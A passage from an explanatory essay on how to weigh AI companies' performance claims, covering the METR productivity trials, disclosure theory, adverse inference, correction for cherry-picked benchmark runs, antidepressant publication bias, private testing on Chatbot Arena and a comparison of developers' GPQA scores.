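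Having several audiences can sometimes keep a company honest. If it exaggerates a model's power in a public report, it may impress investors but will also worry regulators. But in private meetings, the company can tell each group what that group wants to hear. Comparing what it tells investors with what it tells regulators is therefore useful, especially before a share sale, when a misleading statement can bring in more money but can also lead to lawsuits.

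### Sincere bias

The reasoning so far assumes that the company knows the truth and chooses what to say about it. People who believe a false claim don't weigh the chance of exposure, so the threat of a fine will not deter them, although it may persuade them to check first. Their interests can still affect what they believe, as with the team that looks for a bug only when its score is disappointing. Researchers have measured how much more often industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor, but these figures do not separate dishonesty from wishful thinking.

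A randomized trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured sincere error more directly. METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

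The programmers completed 246 tasks. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The margin of error ran from 2% to 39% longer, so even at the lower end the programmers were wrong about the direction of the effect. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

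These programmers were not generally bad at judging time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match. The 19% figure came from times they reported. They could say how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition, which nobody can observe for a single task. Claims that a product saves time or prevents harm depend on this kind of judgement, so sincerity is weak evidence for them unless somebody has made the comparison.

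The trial does not show that AI slows programmers down in general. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the size of the projects and the programmers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown, and they thought AI might speed up work on new or unfamiliar code. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimated that if results varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, a repeat of the trial could show either a large slowdown or a large speedup.

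The measured slowdown is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both margins include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

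METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because more programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. A pay cut to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse. The missing people and tasks were likely those that AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured. It also believes AI was helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

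METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because every participant used AI, the pilot does not show how much either model helped compared with having none.

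People's own estimates are much higher than anything in the two experiments that compared work with and without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the typical answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. These estimates can differ without anyone lying. A researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour that would have taken two days by hand, but without AI she might never have built it.

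Some answers were probably too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Anthropic's staff gave even higher estimates of their own productivity in informal polls, averaging about 12 times with the company's best internal model. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people on the same measure. So although AI tools have improved a great deal since then, there is little evidence on whether people have become better at judging how much the tools help them. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards thinking that knowing about the 2025 result made them more accurate, but it may also have made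 them too cautious.

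## What to infer when data are withheld

The chatbot company's refusal to release the test set behind its 98% figure is some evidence that the test or the result is poor, because a company with a good test and a good result has more reason to publish them. In economic theory, under certain assumptions, a refusal is almost proof of this. Those assumptions rarely all hold, so a refusal is usually weaker evidence, and sometimes hardly evidence at all.

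### Unraveling

Suppose an inspector scores every chatbot maker's safeguards from 0 to 100 and gives each company a certificate showing its score. The scores are spread evenly across the scale. A company can publish its certificate or withhold it, but can't forge one. Customers pay more for better safeguards. When a company publishes nothing, customers assume its safeguards are as good as the average among companies that publish nothing.

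At first no company publishes its score, so customers assume that a silent company scores 50. A company that scores 80 loses business when customers assume it scores 50, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. The silent companies now all score between 0 and 50, and customers lower their estimate to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 then have a reason to publish, which lowers the estimate to 12.5, and so on. After six rounds, the estimate is below 1.

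In the end, only a company that scores 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this argument unraveling. Rational audiences assume that a company that withholds its result has the worst possible one, so every company with a better result publishes. Companies can foresee this outcome, so they could also publish at once instead of going through the rounds.

The same reasoning applies to vague statements. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says that the box contains at least six apples, it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers therefore assume the poorest quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed. By this reasoning, a customer should believe the least favourable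 reading of the chatbot company's announcement, rather than treat it only as the worst case that the wording allows.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result without reasoning in rounds. A seller can always reveal everything, so no seller will accept a rating below its true quality. Buyers who understand how sellers behave give ratings that are correct on average. If no rating is too low and the average is correct, none can be too high either, so no seller gains by hiding anything.

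These proofs depend on demanding assumptions. Buyers must be able to verify whatever the seller reveals. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Revealing the information must also cost nothing, and buyers must know that the seller has it. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Finally, buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence, and sellers must expect them to.

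The chatbot company's test set comes fairly close to meeting the first assumption, because if the company published the prompts, anyone could send them to the chatbot and count the refusals. It meets the third because the company says it has the test set. But disclosure carries a risk, since publishing the prompts could help attackers.

### Doubt about whether the data exist

A company that never ran a test can't easily prove that it isn't hiding a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, they withhold it because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes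 a similar case, in which a seller's test of a product occasionally gives an inconclusive result. If the test shows that the product is poor, the seller says nothing, and buyers think the test may have been inconclusive.

Let *q* be the probability that a company has a test result, and measure quality from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Companies publish results above some threshold *t* and hide the rest. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so *t* must equal the audience's estimate of a silent company's quality:

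*t* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *qt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

On the right-hand side, a share 1 − *q* of all companies have no result, and their average quality is ½. A share *qt* have a result below the threshold and hide it, and their average quality is *t*/2. Dividing by the total share of silent companies gives the average quality of the silent ones. Rearranging gives *qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution is:

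*t* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) ÷ *q*

If *q* is 0.75, then √(1 − *q*) is 0.5, and *t* is (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or one third. Counting companies gives the same answer. Out of 400 companies, 100 have no result, and their average quality is 50 on the 0-to-100 scale. The other 300 have results, and the lowest-scoring third of them, 100 companies, hide scores that average about 17. The audience therefore sees 200 silent companies, whose average quality is about 33, the same as the lowest published score.

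If three in four companies have data, a silent company is as likely to be hiding a bad result as to have no data, and the audience should lower its estimate from 50 to 33. The estimate should fall further if the company is more likely to have data.

| Chance that a company has a result | Audience's estimate of a silent company | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
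| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 96% | 17 | 80% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

In this model, companies scoring below 9 can hide their results even if there is only a 1% chance that a company has no data. But companies with above-average results never hide them, because the threshold for disclosure is always below the average.

Finding out whether the data exist is therefore worthwhile. If a reader learns from a job advertisement or a former employee that a silent company did run the test, the estimate in the 75% case drops from 33 to 17. Dye showed in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that companies are also more willing to publish bad results when investors are more likely to know whether the company has results at all.

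The chatbot company can't use doubt about whether data exist to explain why it withheld its test set, since it has told everyone that the test set exists. But it could use such doubt to hide other results. If the safeguards failed in Spanish and outsiders don't know whether the company tested them in Spanish, they can't tell whether it is hiding the result or never ran the test. A direct question, such as "Did you test any language other than English?", makes this harder because the company would have to lie to mislead people, rather than just say nothing.

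### When disclosure is costly

Smith suggests that where managers clearly have the information, the cost of disclosure is a more likely explanation for their silence. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia studied this possibility in the early 1980s. In their models, everyone knows that the company has a result, but publishing it costs a fixed amount *c*, perhaps because competitors can use it. The company publishes only if its quality is high enough to make up for the cost, so the threshold *T* satisfies:

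*T* − *c* = average quality of companies below *T*

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and only companies above a threshold *T* publish. Silent companies then average *T*/2. A company at the threshold would gain *T*/2 by publishing, which must equal the cost of publishing, so the threshold is twice the cost. If publishing costs a company as much as losing 10 points of quality, only companies above 20 publish, and the audience should rate a silent company at 10. If it costs 30 points, the threshold is 60 and the audience should rate a silent company at 30. At 50 points or more, nobody publishes, so the audience should still rate a silent company at 50, the average for all companies.

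In this model, a company with a fairly good result may keep quiet. If publishing costs 30, for example, companies scoring between 50 and 60 withhold their results even though they are above average. The higher the real cost of publishing, the less the audience should hold silence against the company. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, adds that in a later model by Verrecchia the threshold for publishing falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does the company more harm.

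Sometimes a company may have a reason to hide good news. Smith reviews models in which news of strong demand attracts new competitors, so a company may withhold it to keep them out. An AI company could similarly withhold a successful safety test because the details would show rivals how to build the same safeguard cheaply. A reader who inferred from its silence that the test had failed would be wrong.

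The cost of disclosure can also change with time. Competitors may gain little from a company's three-year-old test data, as may attackers from prompts that no longer work on any chatbot. Zhu points out that the threshold falls as the cost of disclosure decreases, which could explain why some companies publish results late. A company's silence becomes more suspicious if it continues long after the original reason for it has stopped applying.

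Real managers also volunteer bad news more often than these models predict. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that found the models could not account for the number of pessimistic forecasts companies issue. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. A company that has published many unflattering results therefore deserves less suspicion when it withholds a result.

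### How people read silence in practice

Unraveling also needs a suspicious enough audience. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

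In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when they heard nothing. If everyone had reasoned as the theory assumes, senders would have reported every number above 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever a sender said nothing. When the researchers asked senders what they expected receivers to guess, their answers were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more.

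The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. That makes the result more relevant to withheld data, because people who read company announcements seldom find out what a secret test set contained. But the players had only a small sum at stake and no time to investigate, so a regulator or an experienced investor may be more suspicious.

Film studios provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Studios usually show films to critics before release, but about one in ten films opened "cold", without such a screening, according to Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012). Films that open cold tend to be below average in quality, according to Camerer and Lovallo, so a filmgoer who sees no reviews on opening day has some reason to expect a bad film.

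Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review*, examined 1,303 widely released films and found that cold openings, in which critics don't see a film before its release, were associated with 10% to 30% more domestic box-office revenue. These films also tended to disappoint fans. Both findings fit the idea that some filmgoers don't treat the lack of reviews as a bad sign. An earlier draft, based on 856 films, found a 15% increase at home but none in foreign markets or DVD sales. This also fits, since critics have usually published their reviews by the time a film reaches those markets.

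But studios choose which films to hide from critics, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect their results. A studio might withhold a horror film because its fans would come anyway, and the film's high revenue would then have little to do with the missing reviews. In their draft, they also ask why studios withheld only 7% of films if doing so brought in 15% more money. They suggest that studios overestimate how suspicious filmgoers are. Studios may also have reasons that the data don't show, such as wanting to stay on good terms with critics.

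The draft estimated that filmgoers take one or two steps of strategic thinking. In the certificate example, a customer who stopped after one step would rate a silent company at 25, and one who stopped after two would rate it at 12.5. Full unraveling would take the estimate to 0. However, a careful reader should not assume 0 when other people are too trusting. If most customers always rate silent companies at 50, every company scoring below 50 will stay silent, and the silent companies will average 25. The reader has to consider both what a perfectly rational audience would believe and what companies expect their audience to believe.

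### Judging a stated reason

Companies that withhold data usually give a reason, and one test based on the models is whether that reason would apply just as much if the data were good. The concern that publishing prompts could help an attacker applies equally whether the chatbot blocked 98% of them or 60%. A fear of losing customers applies only to the bad result. Companies seldom give that fear as their reason, though it can be their real motive when they state a better one.

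Trade secrets are the hardest case to judge. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, developed a theory of why companies disclose selectively. His 1985 paper defined proprietary information as anything whose disclosure could change a company's future earnings. By that definition, an embarrassing result counts as proprietary if disclosing it would drive customers away. A narrower definition, covering only information a competitor could use to improve its own product, is more useful for judging a company's excuse for withholding data.

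A reason may be perfectly good and still cover only part of what the company has withheld.

| Stated reason | What it can justify withholding | What the company could usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Users' names, messages and other details that identify them | Total counts, the grading rules, and results for large groups of users |
| Trade secrets | The design of the filters and the methods for training them | The number of requests, the share blocked in each language, and the number of test runs |
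| Dangerous content | Working prompts and the chatbot's harmful replies | The mix of subjects, harmless examples, and how often graders agreed |

The last column has exceptions. A table that lists only three users in a small town may identify them, and a breakdown by subject may show attackers where the filters are weakest. But the company should be able to explain what problem publishing the particular item would cause.

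Next, the reader can ask whether more limited access would address the company's concern. The company could publish a table with the sensitive rows blacked out, let someone inspect the prompts under a confidentiality agreement, or use technical methods that prove some results without revealing the data. If it refuses all of these, its stated reason explains less of its behaviour. It may still have an honest reason to refuse, especially if it is small, because an inspection takes staff time and a careless inspector can leak the data.

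A reader can often learn more by asking for data that would be harmless to release than by asking for everything. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 75% chance that the 98% figure gives a fair picture. If nine in ten companies with fair figures would refuse to release their prompts, and all companies with misleading figures would refuse, a refusal lowers that chance only to about 73%. If the reader instead asks for the results by language, and two in ten companies with fair figures would refuse, compared with eight in ten with misleading figures, a refusal lowers it to about 43%. These rates are invented, but they show why the reader should ask for something that the company's stated reason for withholding data does not cover.

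The company's past behaviour is also evidence. If it published its whole test set in spring, when the chatbot scored 99%, but said in autumn that releasing such test sets was too dangerous, readers should ask what changed. There may be a good reason, such as attackers having used the spring prompts. One such change proves little, but a company that consistently publishes flattering details and cites security to withhold unflattering ones is probably deciding what to release based on the results.

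It counts in the company's favour if it set its rule before it knew the results. A written policy from January never to release prompts can't be a reaction to a bad score in March, although the company may have expected one when it wrote the policy.

A company that really can't show its data may still be able to offer a guarantee. Grossman argued that where sellers can't prove their quality, rational buyers will be suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full warranty. His argument assumes that only the seller's quality affects the chance of a breakdown. That assumption doesn't fit chatbots well, because a customer who connects one to unsafe software can cause a failure that the company could not have prevented. Offering only a partial guarantee is therefore a weak warning sign, but refusing to offer any guarantee is a stronger one.

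An excellent reason for secrecy removes some or all of the grounds for thinking that the data are bad, but it is still not evidence that they are good.

### Adverse inference in court

When a party fails to produce evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, meaning that it concludes, or lets a jury conclude, that the evidence would have hurt that party. In the English case *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The goldsmith did not produce the jewel in court, so the judge told the jury to assume that it was of the finest quality that would fit the setting. The jury had to assume whatever was worst for the goldsmith and still consistent with the known facts, much as Grossman's buyers do with the apples.

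The goldsmith's side had taken the jewel, and only that side could show what it was worth. Modern courts are more cautious when evidence may have disappeared by accident. Since 2015, Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has applied to electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost because it did not take reasonable care. If the information cannot be restored or replaced, a judge may tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to that party, but only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that information lost through carelessness could have helped either side. Similarly, in Dye's model, silence is weaker evidence when it can also have innocent causes.

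Courts also refuse some inferences that might be accurate. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not tell a jury that a defendant's refusal to testify is evidence of guilt. An innocent person may be more willing to testify than a guilty one, so the refusal may well be evidence, but using it would punish people for exercising a constitutional right. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Court accepted that the Constitution does not forbid such inferences against parties in civil cases.

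A reader can usually infer less from a company's silence than a court can from a party's refusal to produce documents. A judge can order the party to hand them over, or let someone inspect them under a protective order that keeps them confidential. Refusing then means more, because the party had a duty to comply and a safe way to do so. The chatbot company has no duty to answer most readers and may never have seen their questions. A reader can partly make up for this by sending the company a specific written request, offering to accept a redacted answer, and allowing reasonable time for a reply. Ignoring a customer who is about to sign a large contract is more telling than ignoring a stranger, because the company had a sale to lose.

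## Correcting for results chosen from a larger set

If the company may have picked its 98% from several results, the reader has to correct for that. To do so, the reader has to know, or guess, how the company chose what to publish.

### The rule of choice

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads, landing heads two times in three, or towards tails, landing heads one time in three. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head is twice as likely if the coin is biased towards heads, so the three heads considered alone give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but the right ratio for the report also depends on why the speaker mentioned those three flips.

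| How the speaker chose what to report | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Decided before flipping to report flips 4, 6 and 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Picked three of the heads at random, having got at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reported every head and no tails | 1/16 | 6% |

In the second case, the report shows only that there were at least three heads, which happens 70% of the time with the tails-biased coin and 99.7% of the time with the other. In the third, the other seven flips must have been tails, so a list of heads is strong evidence for the tails-biased coin.

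The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which hides $100,000. The host opens door 2, which has nothing behind it, and offers to let her switch to door 3. Whether she should switch depends on the host's rule for opening doors, though she sees the same thing under each of the following rules. If he always opens an empty door that she didn't pick, she should switch. He had to open door 2 if the money is behind door 3, but he could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1, so door 3 is now twice as likely as door 1. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the money, she should keep door 1.

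In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky explained that when a speaker argues for only one side, a listener's belief should rise with each good point and then drop when the speaker finishes, because the listener now knows that there are no more points to come. The listener can end up believing the claim less than before the speaker began. Gwern's *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models arguments as draws from a distribution and finds that a weak argument from a selective source can rationally lower belief in its conclusion. If a company tests its chatbot in 20 languages and boasts only that it blocked 80% of harmful requests in French, the other 19 results are probably worse.

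This reasoning can become an excuse for ignoring unwelcome facts. Yudkowsky warns that people who already know their side's strongest arguments have no reason to imagine more whenever an opponent makes a good point. A critic who has studied the chatbot's failures for months should still count a real success in its favour, even though the company chose to mention it.

### The best of *n* runs

Suppose a chatbot's true score on a test, meaning its average over a very large number of runs, is 70. Scores on single runs vary by chance, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds fall between 66 and 74. The company runs the test ten times and publishes the highest score.

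A single run has a 6.7% chance of reaching 76. The chance that all ten runs fall short is 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 50%. So the company has an even chance of being able to announce 76 or more for a chatbot that deserves 70. In general:

expected best score = true mean + *e*ₙ × standard deviation

Here *e*ₙ is the expected highest of *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column of the table gives the true mean that a reader should infer from a published best score of 76, found by solving the formula for the mean.

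| Runs (*n*) | *e*ₙ | Expected best if the true mean is 70 | True mean inferred from a best score of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.3 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 76.2 | 69.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 77.5 | 68.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 79.0 | 67.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 80.0 | 66.0 |

If the company says it ran the test ten times, the reader subtracts 6.2 points and gets about 70. If it won't give the number, the reader can estimate a range. The top of the range is the announced score, which needs no correction if the company ran the test only once. For the bottom, the reader guesses the largest plausible number of runs from their cost and the time available. If a run takes a day and the company finished the chatbot three weeks before the announcement, it had time for about 20 runs, one after another, which puts the true mean between 68.5 and 76. The guess can be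 rough, because going from 10 runs to 100 lowers the estimate by less than four points. A customer who needs a score of 65 can go ahead without knowing the number of runs, but one who needs 72 has to ask for it.

The correction also requires the standard deviation. The reader could calculate it if the company published the scores of all its runs, but could then average those scores and would not need the correction. Without them, the reader can roughly estimate the standard deviation from the number of questions. If each run uses a fresh sample of *N* questions and the chatbot gets a share *p* of them right, luck in the sample produces a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). With 130 questions and a true score of 70%, that is 4 percentage points.

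With 2,000 requests and a true rate of 98%, the standard error is only 0.3 points, and publishing the best of ten runs would add about half a point to the reported rate. A small test is much easier to exploit. Weak safeguards with a one in 30 chance of blocking at least 49 requests out of 50 have a 29% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. But a large test doesn't prevent a party from choosing between different kinds of test. If one set of requests is blunt and another is devious, the gap between their scores isn't due to chance, and adding more requests of each kind won't close it.

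The formula overcorrects when the company chooses among versions that really differ. If real differences in quality account for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the highest-scoring of ten versions has a true score of about 73 on average. Half of its lead over the average version would disappear if somebody tested it again.

### When selection does no harm

A reader who knows that a result was selected can sometimes learn more from it than from a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger set with the same number of random results, and finds that the selected results are more informative when the random error is normally distributed and the audience expects the selection.

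In the chatbot example, a single random run has a standard deviation of 4. The best of ten runs varies less, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, because extreme results are rare in a normal distribution and the highest of ten tends to land in about the same place each time. A reader who knows that *n* is 10 and subtracts 6.2 points will be about as accurate as one who sees the average of three random runs. The average of all ten would be more accurate still, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

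Selection does harm when luck occasionally produces very high scores. If a grading bug adds 20 points to one run in ten, a single random run has a 10% chance of containing the bug, but a set of ten runs has a 65% chance of including at least one that does, and that run will probably have the highest score. Di Tillio and colleagues state the exact condition in terms of the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a given result divided by the probability of getting that result or a lower one. Selection always helps if the ratio of a better product's reverse hazard rate to a worse product's rises as the result gets higher, and always harms if the ratio falls.

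The theory assumes a sophisticated audience. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on an earlier version of this model. People playing the researcher selected data much as the theory predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed significantly from its predictions. Those playing the researcher always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample. A company may therefore gain from selecting its results even when a careful reader could have corrected for the selection.

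### Antidepressant trials

Outsiders can rarely compare the published results with the full set. Drug trials are an exception, because companies must register in advance every trial they intend to use to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency reviews the results whether or not a journal publishes them.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive outcome, and 3 were reported as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would have seen positive results in 94% of trials (48 of 51), compared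 with 51% in the FDA's reviews.

The published trials also made the drugs look more effective, with an effect size 32% larger than in the FDA's data. (Effect size is the difference in improvement between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation.) *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* puts the effects in the FDA's data 10% to 41% below the published ones, depending on the drug. For fluoxetine, sold as Prozac, the figure was 10% even though every trial had been published, because articles can also leave out or change analyses. So the published results may be incomplete even when no trial is missing.

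Someone who relied on the published trials to choose between an antidepressant and another treatment would have overestimated the antidepressant's benefit. That doesn't mean the drugs are useless, since the FDA also had the unpublished trials when it approved them.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared newer antidepressants with older ones. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of drugs approved after 2008 to the original 74. Subtracting the 2008 counts from the new totals suggests that journals published all 15 of the newer positive trials and about 11 of the 16 negative ones (69%, compared with 39% of negative trials for the older drugs). The subtraction assumes that both studies classified the older trials the same way, so the size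 of the improvement is uncertain.

Of the 105 trials in the combined set, 52 were negative, and journals published 25 of those. Ten of the 25 became positive in print because their articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Another five had abstracts claiming that the treatment worked. That left 10 plainly negative articles among the 77 published. Without the FDA's reviews, nobody could have known that the ten negative trials reported as positive had failed by their original plans.

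### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI companies can select among versions of a model as well as among tests. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for the better answer. Its operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Developers can also enter unreleased models under anonymous labels and see the results privately.

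In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, while Google had tested 10 and academic laboratories none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they abandoned, so they could release only the best one. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the same leaderboard, and they acknowledged this interest.

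To see how far scores could differ by chance alone, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena correctly replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, which were about 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95% margins, two identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. But a developer who can enter many copies can exploit these chance differences. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

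The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues gave two figures from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and one of about 50 points from 20. They can't both be right for the same simulation, since the best of 20 should be at least as high on average as the best of 10. Arena objected that the gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. Its own simulation used identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

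Arena's figure is probably the better estimate of the gain from luck alone at 3,000 votes, but its policy allows a score after 1,000. The gain shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of votes, so at 1,000 it would be about 19 points. Arena also pointed out that users keep voting after release. These new votes dilute the lucky ones, and an equal number of them would roughly halve the gain, but by then the press may already have reported the higher score.

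*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by the operators, distinguishes a variant that is better from one that was lucky, and argues that helping developers find the better one is part of a benchmark's job. This is fair as long as the public gets the variant that earned the score, which did not happen with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed model was a version customized "to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the version Meta had released publicly.

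Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025. Singh and colleagues counted four private Cohere variants on the main leaderboard, all for their own experiments, and said Cohere had never tested privately before.

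LMArena later changed its rules somewhat. The policy it published in September 2025 explicitly allows all developers to test several variants before release. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site introduced a "preliminary" tag the same month for models that it had first tested anonymously. The tag stays until enough people have voted on the released model.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to set a limit, such as three, on how many variants a developer can test at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Developers still receive private results and can withdraw an unreleased model before testing ends. Only tests of public models must run to completion. A reader who sees the preliminary tag should therefore treat the score as the best of an unknown number of scores. Once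 Arena removes the tag, luck matters much less, though the developer may still have picked the variant that best suits the site's voters.

### Questions that expose selection

The makers of the chatbot could have chosen its 98% at several points, and each calls for a separate question.

| What the company could choose among | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Runs | How many times did you run this test, including any runs that you stopped early or threw away? |
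| Variants | How many versions of the chatbot and its filters did you test, and do customers get the one that scored 98%? |
| Outcomes | What else did you measure, such as other languages, longer conversations or harmless requests blocked by mistake? |
| Analyses | How many ways of grading the replies or excluding requests did you try? |

If the company runs each of three versions five times and grades the replies under two rules, it has 30 figures to choose from, even though nobody there may remember making more than a few decisions. Treating these as 30 independent runs would correct too much, because the same replies graded in two ways will usually get similar scores, but it gives the reader an upper limit on the correction. Checking many outcomes also makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. If a new filter does nothing and the company checks 20 unrelated outcomes, each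 with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent improvement.

For each row of the table, the reader should also ask what the company fixed before it saw any results. If it specified the version, the requests, the grading rule and the number of runs in advance, and then reported the result of that test, the figure needs no correction for selection, however many other tests it ran. The best proof is a dated plan that somebody outside the company received before the first run. A plan released only after the announcement is weaker evidence, since the company may have written several and released the one that fit its results.

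The discarded run that scored 81% may have had a real fault, but the company should be able to say what the fault was and whether it checked the run that scored 98% for the same fault. If it can't provide the discarded scores or a list of its runs, it may at least be willing to give the lowest score and the average, neither of which would help an attacker.

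## Deciding how far to believe the claim

A figure can be wrong even if the company did not pick it from several others, so the reader still has to decide how likely the 98% is to be true. It helps to know how often similar claims have held up when somebody checked them.

### How often developers' test scores hold up

AI developers' own scores have held up well on one well-known public test, GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the GPQA science questions. Epoch AI ran the test on eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer, and compared its results with the developers' published scores.

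| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
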